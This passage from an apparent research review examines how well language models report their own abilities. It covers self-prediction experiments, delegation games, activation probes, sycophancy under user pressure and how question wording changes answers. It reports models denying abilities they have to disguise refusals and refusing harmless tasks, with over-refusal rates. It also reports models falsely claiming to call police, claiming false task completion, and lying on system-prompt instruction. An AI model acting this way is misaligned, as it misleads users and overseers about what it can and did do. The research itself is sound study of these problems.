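Preliminary tests also suggest how seeing the questions helps. The researchers asked six models to predict their own results and one another's, by name. When the models saw only a description of the capability evaluation, they predicted their own results about as well (+0.16) as other models' (+0.15), and every other model predicted Llama 3.3's results better than Llama 3.3 did. When they saw the questions, they predicted their own results better (+0.41) than other models' (+0.21). But even their predictions about other models matched the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21).

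A likely explanation is that a model starts to work on a question as it reads it, and how well this goes affects its prediction, whether the prediction is about itself or another model. If so, a model asked "Can you solve this?" with the problem attached could use information that it lacks when asked "Can you solve problems like this?" The effect may be small, however, since in the final test the models' answers on the capability evaluation fitted their own results only 0.03 better than they fitted other models' results.

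Newer models' self-reports were not clearly better. On four evaluations that suited all the models, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Across the twelve entries, models with higher measured accuracy tended to have better self-reports, but the trend was not statistically significant. Some improvement with scale therefore remains possible.

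### What changes when the question says "you"

The word "you" did consistently shift predictions in the model's favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. When models could see the items, the gap was 9 points. On the capability evaluation, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points without the items and 2 with them. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned in advance.

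A model can rate itself above other AI systems and still underestimate its own accuracy. When models saw only the subject descriptions, they underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points on average, and that of AI in general by 15. When they could see the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points and that of AI in general by 5.

The researchers also varied the wording to find out why the answers differed. When they changed only the subject of the final question, from "you" to a capable AI assistant, the share of answers of exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%. When a model was asked how often it "would" give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, it tended to answer with a policy, in effect "I would not". When the question was about AI assistants, the same model tended to estimate a frequency, sometimes reasoning that assistants trained on human preferences give great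 weight to a confident user.

Explaining more fully what the test measured did not help much either. On reward hacking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to zero when the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points. The explanation improved predictions only on the capability evaluation, and only slightly, perhaps because failing a chemistry question is not shameful.

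The question about AI in general seemed to produce less flattering answers, but it appeared more accurate only when the description addressed the model as "you". In that case, changing only the final subject to AI in general raised the correlation from +0.11 to +0.19. When the description was also in the third person, the two subjects gave almost the same result (+0.07 and +0.06). The researchers also found no relationship between how a model's answers about itself differed from its answers about AI in general and how its behaviour differed from that of other models.

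These results are mostly about "would you" questions, which concern conduct, but a model can also answer "can you" with a statement of policy. A user who wants to estimate performance may do better to ask for a frequency, such as how many of 20 similar problems the model would solve.

### Training a model on its own behaviour

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own replies to a prompt, then trained a second on records of the first model's behaviour to predict the same features. The first model predicted itself better, which they took as evidence that it had access to information about itself that the second lacked. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

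Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with questions such as what the second word of the model's reply would be. Llama 3.3's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its ability to predict its behaviour across whole categories of situations hardly changed (self-report went from +0.18 to +0.19). Three other models showed a similar pattern.

They hypothesise that a model can learn to predict a feature of a single reply because the computation that produces the reply already contains the relevant information. No single computation contains a rate over many situations, so the model could only memorise that rate for the kinds of situation covered in training. If they are right, a model might learn to answer "Can you translate this?" for a text in front of it more easily than "Can you translate Finnish?"

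The researchers also trained four models directly on their own measured rates, to predict how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when the question was worded so that "yes" endorsed it than when "no" did. Predictions for new categories improved for all four, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (+0.95) than with its new behaviour (+0.85).

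Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3, whose behaviour changed the most, but their figures do not support this. Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better (+0.93) than its old behaviour (+0.74). A change in behaviour therefore does not always make the predictions outdated, but it does require researchers to measure the behaviour again after training.

The training brought no consistent improvement on the capability evaluation. On DiscrimEval, self-reports improved, but in most cases predictions based on other models' results improved too. Training had made these models behave more like the others, which made them easier to predict without any self-knowledge. After the researchers subtracted this effect, a gain of 0.07 to 0.29 remained, depending on the model.

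*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) covers a wider range of questions, with nine types that include "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" and whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. It subtracts from each model's score what the model would get by following a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. For example, a model whose answer changes in 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting no change, so that score shows no skill.

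The 18 models tested had some skill at predicting their own behavior but made simple mistakes. In one example, a misleading sentence added to an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. Models had performed similarly poorly on Ezra and colleagues' earlier Self-Execution Benchmark.

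Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller models with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions, and all three improved. But when they used one model to predict another's behaviour, they found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. A Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself could, although Qwen and GPT-OSS did have an advantage in predicting themselves on one type of question. The improvement from training may therefore have come from a better understanding of language models in general.

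### Choosing when to hand over a question

A model's choices can also reveal what it knows about its abilities. In the delegation game, the model first sees examples of an imaginary teammate's performance. It then sees a series of difficult questions and chooses whether to answer each one or pass it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible. The researchers have already tested the model on the same questions, so they can check whether it passes the teammate the ones it would get wrong. This avoids the problem of polite or flattering self-reports, because the model never has to say how good it is.

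*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, tested 11 models. Choosing which questions to answer improved accuracy by more than chance for eight models on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but for only two on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. Part of the difference came from the format, since several models that failed on the factual questions succeeded when they could see four possible answers.

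Response bias explains some of the rest. GPT-4o kept too many of the factual questions, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed on too many. The researchers therefore also correlated each model's choice to answer with whether it had been right in the earlier test. On this measure, most models showed some ability in both formats to distinguish questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but the highest correlation was only 0.32.

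Some of that ability could come from recognising hard questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models and controlled statistically for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. Where possible, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still chose better than these factors would explain, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets of questions.

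For some models, Ackerman could also measure how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers in the earlier test. An even spread means the model was unsure. This measure predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model, even after the same controls. This is what one would expect if the model's choice depends on some internal measure of its own uncertainty.

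The game is good evidence that models can act on more than the obvious signs of difficulty. But the controls did not include other models' results on the same questions. A question that is easy for people may be hard for nearly every language model, and a model could have learned this without knowing anything specific to itself. Adding other models' average accuracy to the controls would test whether this explains the result.

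Success in the game also depends on a model's willingness to delegate. Some models rarely handed a question to their teammate, even when the examples showed that the teammate was always right. Ackerman suggests that training may have made them reluctant to delegate. A model may therefore have useful information about its chances of answering correctly and not act on it.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

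*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The estimates were good for questions like those used in training and partly carried over to new kinds of task, though they were less well calibrated there. Because the models were trained specifically to make these estimates, the study left open how much information an ordinary model holds about what it knows.

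Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for it without changing the model. They used a model's *activations*, the numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and record its activations before it writes anything.
2. Let it answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right, *μ*<sub>right</sub>, and for those it got wrong, *μ*<sub>wrong</sub>.
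4. Score a new question by how far its activations lie in the direction from the second average to the first.

With *w* = *μ*<sub>right</sub> − *μ*<sub>wrong</sub> and *m* as the midpoint between the two averages, the score for activations *h* is:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

A higher score from the classifier predicts a correct answer. The researchers built it from trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with predictors that used only the question's text. These predictors were trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, so they could learn which questions were hard for that model.

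The best text-only predictor was slightly better than the classifier on new trivia questions, but the classifier beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on the locations of cities, 10 to 22 on birth years and 28 to 39 on simple arithmetic. It did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Its score was also related to whether a model replied "I don't know", so the signal may influence what models say.

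The classifier predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did, which shows that activations can contain information about success that the model's answer leaves out. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the classifier was trained on graded answers and the model was given none. However, as few as 160 examples were enough for the classifier to work well.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap in the answers themselves. Classifiers trained on the models' activations identified the correct option more often than the models chose it.

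None of this proves that the information is about the model itself, because the model's activations may represent a question's general difficulty better than the text-only predictors do. One could test this by checking whether a model's activations predict its own results better than they predict another model's, particularly on questions where the two models differ.

It is also unclear what such classifiers detect. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that a model usually judges its own answers correctly. A classifier trained to recognise correct answers could therefore be detecting the model's judgement instead. To separate the two, Lu collected right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right, keeping only cases where its judgement was fairly confident.

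A classifier that detects correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. In tests on four models, classifiers trained only on correctness more often did the opposite. When they were trained on mathematics and tested on questions about films, or the reverse, the chance of this was 57% to 87%. Lu also separated the activation patterns associated with judgement and with correctness. The judgement pattern carried over between subjects for every model, while the correctness pattern did not.

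Lu recorded activations at the end of an answer rather than before it, and selected cases where judgement and correctness disagreed. The results therefore do not show that the classifiers in *No Answer Needed* have the same fault. Those classifiers could still be detecting a model's confidence, including misplaced confidence. Such a signal would be useful if it predicted success better than the model's stated estimate, but it would not reveal abilities that the model wrongly judged itself to lack.

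Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar experiment, training a classifier to predict a model's measured rates from its activations as it answers questions about itself. If the classifier predicted the rates accurately when the model's answers were wrong, the model would have the information but leave it out of its answers. If the classifier failed too, the information might be absent or in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

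## Abilities claimed or denied for conversational reasons

A model with good information about its abilities could still give a false answer if the conversation favoured a false answer. This is easiest to see when the model's answer changes with the subject or the situation while its ability stays the same.

### Denials that depend on the subject

In *Won't vs. Can't*, Anthropic tried many subjects besides the cat and the bomb, changing only the subject in a prompt that began "morality aside". Claude 3 Sonnet also said yes for a mango, a cute puppy, a person skiing and two friends, and no for death, tear gas, a demonic zombie puppy and one person bullying another.

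The denials were general. When asked about the bomb, the model replied that it could not create visual art with ASCII characters "or any other medium", but its own drawing of the cat shows that this was false. If it had said only that it could not draw bombs, an evaluator would have needed a drawing of a bomb to refute it.

The researchers paired pleasant subjects with unpleasant ones, and the model made this switch from yes to no in about three quarters of the pairs. It never denied the ability for the pleasant subject while claiming it for the unpleasant one. The consistent direction of the switch is better evidence than the three-quarters figure, because the post does not give the number of pairs and the researchers picked the examples it shows. In one doubtful example, the reply about two friends began with "yes" but then denied that the model could generate new ASCII art, and Anthropic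 still counted it as a yes.

The effect persisted even though the user said every time that no drawing was needed. The model still drew the cat and the puppy, and offered to draw the skier. It could have answered yes for the bomb without producing anything objectionable.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies about GitHub also depended on the subject. The prompt was a command to search for the top repository on a subject, but many of the replies were about whether the model could search. It listed repositories for delicious fish, goodness and singing robins, but replied that it could not search GitHub for rotten fish, badness and fighting robins. It also produced a list for the biblical story of Job but not for the rape of Dinah. As with the drawings, some pairs showed no such difference, and in no pair did the model comply only for the more unpleasant subject.

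Since this model had no internet access, the lists were more likely to mislead a user than the denials were. The pairs may differ in more than pleasantness. The model listed repositories for nutritional supplements but not for magic potions, and it may have seen fewer repositories about potions in training.

The Firefox case is a single anecdote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had always or almost always hit the right icon in earlier sessions, which makes an accident less likely but still possible.

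Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often its models behave like this, or why. All three models date from 2024.

### Why the subject might matter

Anthropic's explanation, that the denials are refusals worded as inability, fits the bomb and the tear gas, which a cautious model might decline to draw. It fits rotten fish less well, since a developer is unlikely to forbid searches about it. An evaluator could test the explanation by asking the model directly to draw "death". If the model drew it, the denial would not have been a disguised refusal. The evaluator could also ask a version of the model without harmlessness training whether it can do these tasks. If the denials disappeared, that training would be the likely cause.

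The denials about GitHub are true if "search" is read more narrowly. "Draw" can also have a narrower meaning. In its reply about the skier, Claude 3 Sonnet said it could not "actually draw" images but could output ASCII art. However, its denial about the bomb explicitly included ASCII characters, so no narrower meaning of "draw" makes it true. A shift in meaning also doesn't explain why the model would read the word more narrowly for unpleasant subjects.

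The wording of the denials suggests that they are learned stock phrases. All five denials that Anthropic shows begin with the same ten words. Most also list things the model cannot do with images (generate, create, edit, manipulate or produce them), and versions of this list appear in two of the "yes" replies. Such a passage would be a correct reply to a user who wanted a photograph. Because a chat model writes one token at a time, the first words of a familiar passage make the rest likely. This could be why the reply about two friends started with a yes and ended with a denial.

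Developers sometimes ask models to phrase refusals as inability. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines whether models follow their developers' written rules, quotes a rule under which OpenAI's assistant should refuse with a short apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request". A model trained to follow this rule would say "I can't help with that" when refusing, whether or not it could do the task.

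The phrases can also change while ability stays the same. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied which parts of a refusal appeared in models' safety training, such as the refusal statement and the reason. The models' results on general tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

Anthropic also suggests that asking whether the model was "physically" able to draw may have left it unsure enough for its "feelings" about the subject to sway the answer. A language model has no body, so it is unclear what "physically" should mean here. If this explanation is right, the subject should matter less when the question leaves out "physically", and also for a task that the model never denies being able to do, such as spelling the word "bomb". Anthropic did not report results for other wordings.

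Sensitive subjects seem to produce refusals even when the task is harmless. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), researchers told models to answer as people from various social groups. On average, the models wrongly refused 14.7% of tasks about whether a text was offensive and 5.6% of tasks about politeness, but only 1.4% of tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The rate for offensiveness ranged from zero to 87% between models, so the effect depends heavily on how a developer trained the model.

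The answer about the ASCII drawings most likely had several causes. The odd question could have left "yes" and "no" almost equally probable, and the unpleasant subject could have made a refusal-like opening more probable. The model would then have continued with the stock passage about images. This could happen without any intent to hide an ability. Deliberate underperformance in evaluations is a different problem because it affects attempts at the task as well as answers about ability.

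### How often models cite inability when they refuse

Recent models rarely cite inability when they refuse harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. In 70% of the refusals, the stated reason was that the act was harmful, illegal or wrong. In 6% it was the model's own rules, and in only 1% it was a lack of ability. The other 23% gave no reason.

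The 1% figure is imprecise. GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals by reason, and its labels matched human ones in 72 of the 77 refusals the researchers checked. With that many errors, the true share could easily be zero or several percent.

Refusals probably use the word "can't" much more often than they claim inability. *SpecEval* records the GPT-4.1 reply "Sorry, I can't assist with that request", which gives no reason and would count among the 23%. GPT-4o refused without a reason 92% of the time. A user who reads "can't" literally will take many of these replies as statements about ability.

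Li and colleagues also studied requests, and questions about ability may produce different refusals. A request for instructions to build a bomb invites a reply about harm, whereas "Are you able to draw a bomb?" makes ability the topic, so a denial of ability is a more natural reply.

Older models' habits don't reliably predict those of newer ones. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026. If training can make apologies this rare within two years, it can presumably also change how often a model says "can't".

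Ordinary counts of refusals do not help much, because many combine inability with unwillingness. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), for example, puts "cannot", "will not" and a lack of access in a single class in its instructions for finding refusals. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divided 16 categories of refusal between inability and impropriety, but its annotators often disagreed. Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed on every reason, but all the prompts were harmful, so a moral reason was nearly always plausible. When requests vary, the text of a refusal is often not enough to distinguish inability from unwillingness.

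Sorting these answers is easier when the evaluator has a record of the facts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses such a record to score agents that handle customers' claims. An agent makes a false statement if it says that something the customer is owed is impossible, or if it invents a technical limitation. Polite or technical phrasing doesn't change the score.

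### Help that models only claim to give

Models also claim abilities they lack, and these claims depend on the conversation too. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight models the role of assistant in places such as a water park, a bar and a library, then presented them with quarrels and injuries. The models could only write text, but many said they were calling the police or sending paramedics. One model, playing a flight attendant's assistant, told a passenger with a burn that it would fan the passenger's arm with its hand.

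Most scenes came in two forms. In one, a single victim described what had happened and asked for help. In the other, several people spoke in front of the assistant as events unfolded. Lee ran each of the 17 versions 100 times on every model, for a total of 13,600 sessions. An automated classifier assigned the initial labels, and people checked and corrected all of them.

Both "I'll call the police" and "Do you want me to call the staff?" counted as false claims because they presuppose a means of contact that the model did not have. Advice to tell a staff member, who would then contact the police, did not count. The table shows how often each model made a false claim. The figures for service settings are averages over six scenes.

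| Model | Service settings, one speaker | Service settings, several speakers | Violence between partners, several speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 81% | 6% |

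No model could telephone anyone in any of these scenes, so the variation doesn't reflect differences in ability. It doesn't follow the seriousness of the situation either. In scenes with several speakers, GPT-5.6 made false claims in every session that involved a disputed restaurant table, but in none that involved a dog bite.

False claims were also common in some ordinary conversations between one user and one assistant. When a water-park visitor reported an injury from a fight over a poolside spot, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to be taking action in 57% of sessions, GPT-5.6 in 95%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5 in all of them.

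Violence between partners produced far fewer false claims, even when one partner had used a blade. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma each reached 40% in one version, so Lee's description of the rates as at the floor in all eight models is too strong. When a single victim reported the violence, no model made a false claim, and 76% to 100% of the replies referred the victim to a crisis hotline.

Lee suggests that a model infers its abilities from its role. A human assistant at a water park could call security, so the model writes as though it could too. Helpfulness training prompts it to respond to distress everywhere, while safety training provides an honest alternative, such as a hotline number, only for well-known dangers. If so, training models to be more protective without telling them what they can do would lead to more false claims. Lee offers this as an interpretation and did not test it.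 Lee also recommends stating the assistant's limits in the system prompt, but the study did not test that either.

Each version used one fixed text, so the 100 sessions show how reliably a model responds to that text, but not how it would respond to the same situation worded differently. The scenes with several speakers also came with instructions about the format of the reply, but these cannot be the whole explanation because they had little effect in the scenes of partner violence.

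Some of the false claims may come from mistaken beliefs about the deployment. An assistant installed in a bar might well have a way to alert security, and a model that hasn't been told otherwise could assume that it does. The offer to fan a passenger's arm is more likely role-play or compliance with the scene, since a text-only assistant has no hands.

Grok 4.5 was probably role-playing as well. When a crew member who had spilled hot coffee on a passenger asked for help, Grok in every session described giving physical care, such as applying a cold compress. Lee suggests that it treated the scene as an immersive simulation. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly gave first-aid advice and left the physical help to the crew member.

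If a model promises to call security during a scene, an evaluator could interrupt to ask, "Are you able to contact security from here?" An answer of no would mean the model had been following the scene when it made the promise, while a yes might mean it is wrong about its tools.

### Promises and missing tools

Assistants without a protective role make similar claims. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise future actions, such as sending a reminder. An agent's ability to keep such a promise depends on whether its deployment includes a scheduler or a memory, and whether the model runs again without a new message from the user. A promise the agent cannot keep is an *empty commitment*. An agent that replies "Done!" when it has done nothing makes a *false action claim*.

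Sometimes the agent has the right tool and promises the reminder but never calls the tool. A "yes" to "Can you remind me?" would then have been true, but the user gets no reminder. An evaluator can recognise all these cases from a single reply and the deployment's configuration, without waiting to see whether the reminder arrives.

A model could promise to follow up without trying to please the user. *Empty Commitments* points out that developers rarely tell a model what will persist after its turn ends. Text written by people contains many promises to follow up, which people can usually keep, and a model that has learnt from this text could make the same promises without any information about its own scheduler.

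*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its own capabilities. The category includes claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, denying abilities it has, and making promises it cannot plausibly keep, such as a promise to keep information private.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it claims to have tools it lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of "input hallucinations", in which a model claims tools it has not been given or invents the content of a missing document. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a reposted press report, Opus 4.7 avoided this error on 89.5% of prompts that asked for an unavailable tool, and Mythos Preview did so on 84.8%. The prompts were designed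 to provoke the error, so it is probably rarer in everyday use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic also used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that several models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flagged only clear-cut cases. These findings concern finished work, and a model that reports its work honestly may still overestimate beforehand what it can do.

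### When the user insists

Users can also influence an answer by doubting it, by insisting, or by showing what they hope to hear. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of it, two of which could easily affect answers about ability. In "stance instability under pressure", a model abandons a correct position because the user objects, even without new information. In "certainty matching", it adjusts its confidence to the user's apparent certainty, beyond or below what the evidence warrants. A user who writes "I'm sure you can do this" might get an estimate of 90% where a doubtful user would get 60%.

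Experiments on other kinds of question show how large such effects can be. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when users made false counterclaims.

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they insist that a model can, or cannot, do a task and then check whether its answers about that ability change while its performance stays the same.

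In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always held to well-established facts, whatever kind of pressure the user applied. On puzzles, they yielded more often when the user's claim took more work to refute. If the same pattern holds for questions about ability, a model's answer about whether it could finish a long program should be easy to sway, because the model cannot easily check. It can check whether it has a search tool if the system prompt lists its tools, so the user's insistence should have less effect on that answer.

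Users are sometimes right about what a model can do, though. The researcher who had watched Claude 3.5 Sonnet browse Wikipedia knew more about its internet access than its reply showed. If the model had changed its answer when the researcher objected, it would have been accepting good evidence. This makes sycophancy harder to identify in answers about ability than in arithmetic, where a user's insistence has no bearing on the sum.

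Developers can also apply pressure through the system prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to knowingly make false statements when a system prompt instructed it to, if it judged the harm to be low. A company could presumably use such a prompt to make its assistant deny a feature it has. Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. When "can" means "may", a user who says "you have permission" can therefore change the answer from no to yes without changing the model's abilities.

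### Identifying compliance in a single case

A model that gives a false answer under pressure might have given the same answer without it, so the false answer alone doesn't show compliance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. By this standard, the replies about pleasant subjects are an important part of the ASCII evidence, because if Claude 3 Sonnet had also denied that it could draw a cat, a mistaken belief about ASCII art would have explained all its denials.

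*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for a model that is not sycophantic. The first is *pressure independence*, which in simplified notation is:

P(answer | pressure, context, question) = P(answer | no pressure, context, question)

The second condition is *evidence responsiveness*: the answer should change when the evidence in the context changes. For an ability question, that evidence might be a list of tools or the results of earlier attempts. This condition is needed because a model that denied every ability would still satisfy the equation.

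An evaluator who suspects that a particular answer was compliance could apply these ideas in four steps:

1. Have the model attempt the task many times, with and without the pressure, using the same tools and grading rule.
2. Ask the ability question many times in neutral terms.
3. Ask it again with a change that carries no information about ability, such as a remark that the user would be delighted by a yes.
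4. Change the real evidence, for example by removing a tool from the list, and ask once more.

Compliance is the best explanation if the model's neutral answers match its performance, and its answers change at step three while its performance does not. Step four checks whether the neutral answers depend on the evidence. When the subject being drawn changes, as with the bomb and the mango, the evaluator has to measure performance on both, because one may be harder to draw.

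Even then, the evaluator learns about a tendency, and any single reply remains partly a matter of chance. Suppose that a model says yes 40% of the time when the question is neutral and 95% of the time when the user insists. If insistence never turns a yes into a no, the probability that it produced a given yes is:

(0.95 − 0.40) / 0.95 ≈ 0.58

The model would have said yes anyway in the other 42% of cases, and nothing in the wording need distinguish them.

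Asking the model to explain its answer would probably not help much. Anthropic describes the ASCII denials as unfaithful explanations, meaning the stated reason misrepresents what caused the reply. A further explanation could be unfaithful too.

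## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Evaluators ask about ability in several ways, and a model's answers can differ without contradicting each other. A model might answer that it can solve a problem, estimate its chance of success at 60%, and still decline the task because failure would have serious consequences. When an answer changes with the wording, the evaluator first has to check whether both versions of the question mean the same thing.

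### What each form asks for

"Can you" is the most ambiguous form because it can introduce either a question or a request. Some published test prompts use it for a request. *The language of prompting* (2023) compared instructions that requested an answer from older models by asking which one they "can", "must" or "would" choose. Changing the verb moved most scores by only a few points, but one fell from about 36 with "can" to about 24 with "must". Rewording a request can therefore also change how well a model performs the task.

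"Are you able to" sounds less like a request than "Can you", though most of the bank clerks in Clark's study treated it as one. It also doesn't specify how good the result has to be. Barkan and colleagues used more precise wording, asking models to predict "whether you would be able to correctly solve the problem". "Would" makes the attempt hypothetical, and "correctly" rules out a yes that means only that the model could attempt the problem.

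"Would you" suits questions about conduct. For example, Blandfort and Pawar asked models in one test in how many of 100 similar situations they would change a correct answer after a user objected. A question about ability must also name the outcome, as in "Would your answer be correct?" Otherwise the model may reply with what it is willing to do.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to get franker answers by changing the style of such questions. They wrote bureaucratic, informal and slang versions, some with a reassurance that models do this sort of thing all the time. In a test of forbidden tool use, Llama 4 Maverick had answered zero for every situation. With slang and the reassurance, it no longer did so, and its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. The same prompt failed with the other models they tried. In another version, they asked models to say how they would really act,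 not what the user might want to hear. Choosing the better version for each small model in hindsight, with or without this request, would have raised the correlation by only 0.07 on average.

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed lets it give a probability instead of a yes or no for tasks it completes only some of the time. Barkan and colleagues, for example, asked, "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly?" But a model can still give nearly the same percentage for every task.

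Asking which of two tasks the model is more likely to get right avoids that problem. In Blandfort and Pawar's final test, these comparisons ranked academic subjects better than direct estimates did (a correlation of +0.29 against +0.06). But the advantage was small in preliminary tests (+0.24 against +0.19), and direct estimates did much better when models could see the exam questions (+0.43 against +0.09).

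A request for a list of limitations leaves the choice of tasks to the model. Kale and Nadadur used a similar request when they had models write tasks that the models could not do. A model can write such a list from general descriptions of AI systems, and the list is weak evidence about anything it omits. For example, a list that includes a lack of internet access but not long multiplication does not amount to a claim that the model can multiply.

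A questionnaire can ask about general *self-efficacy*, psychologists' term for a person's belief that they can carry out tasks or learn what they need to know. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate general claims about themselves, such as that they could always solve difficult problems with enough effort. That claim names no task, so no single attempt can show that a rating is wrong.

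Finally, an evaluator can offer a choice in which failure has a cost. After describing a one-dollar contract, Barkan and colleagues asked, "Would you like to accept this contract?" The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it accepts. If success earns *g*, failure costs *l* and the chance of success is *p*, accepting is profitable on average when:

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* > 0, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

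Suppose a model is offered a task that pays one dollar if it succeeds and loses it one dollar if it fails, while declining pays nothing. Accepting is profitable on average only if the model's chance of success is above 50%. If the penalty rises to three dollars, the chance must be above 75%. A model that accepts the first offer and declines the second acts as though its chance of success is between 50% and 75%, assuming that its choices maximise average profit.

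*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different choice, between answering the question ("SELF-SOLVE") and passing it to a stronger system ("DELEGATE"). The right decision then also depends on the other system, so "DELEGATE" does not mean that the model can't answer the question. A model with a 70% chance of success should accept the one-dollar contract, but it should delegate if only accuracy matters and the stronger system has a 90% chance.

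### Whether models tend to say yes

Survey researchers call a tendency to agree with statements, whatever they say, *acquiescence bias*. If chat models had a strong bias of this kind, a yes to an ability question would mean very little. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five models using 7,595 questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence was a definition or whether a clause limited a party's liability. Seven of the nine tasks were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. The models answered each question in five wordings, with instructions to reply in a single word:

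- a neutral question with two labels, such as "What kind of clause is this?" ("valid" or "void")
- a yes/no question about the first label ("Is this clause valid?")
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, all five models accepted the first label less often when the question proposed it, the opposite of what a habit of agreeing should produce. Compared with the neutral wording, the yes/no question increased rejections of the label by 31% to 203%, and "Do you agree" increased them by 29% to 187%. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. With the yes/no question, the change in rejections ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish.

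Braun concludes that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether or not it meant agreement. The claim about agreement rests on the "disagree" wording, where "no" means that the label applies. Braun compared these "no" answers with the answers to the neutral wording that *rejected* the label, but should have compared them with those that chose it. All five models answered "no" to the "disagree" wording less often than they chose the label under the neutral wording. The table uses Braun's counts for English, and its first four columns of figures show how often each model applied the first label.

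| Model | Neutral | Yes/no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | Yes answers to the last two questions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

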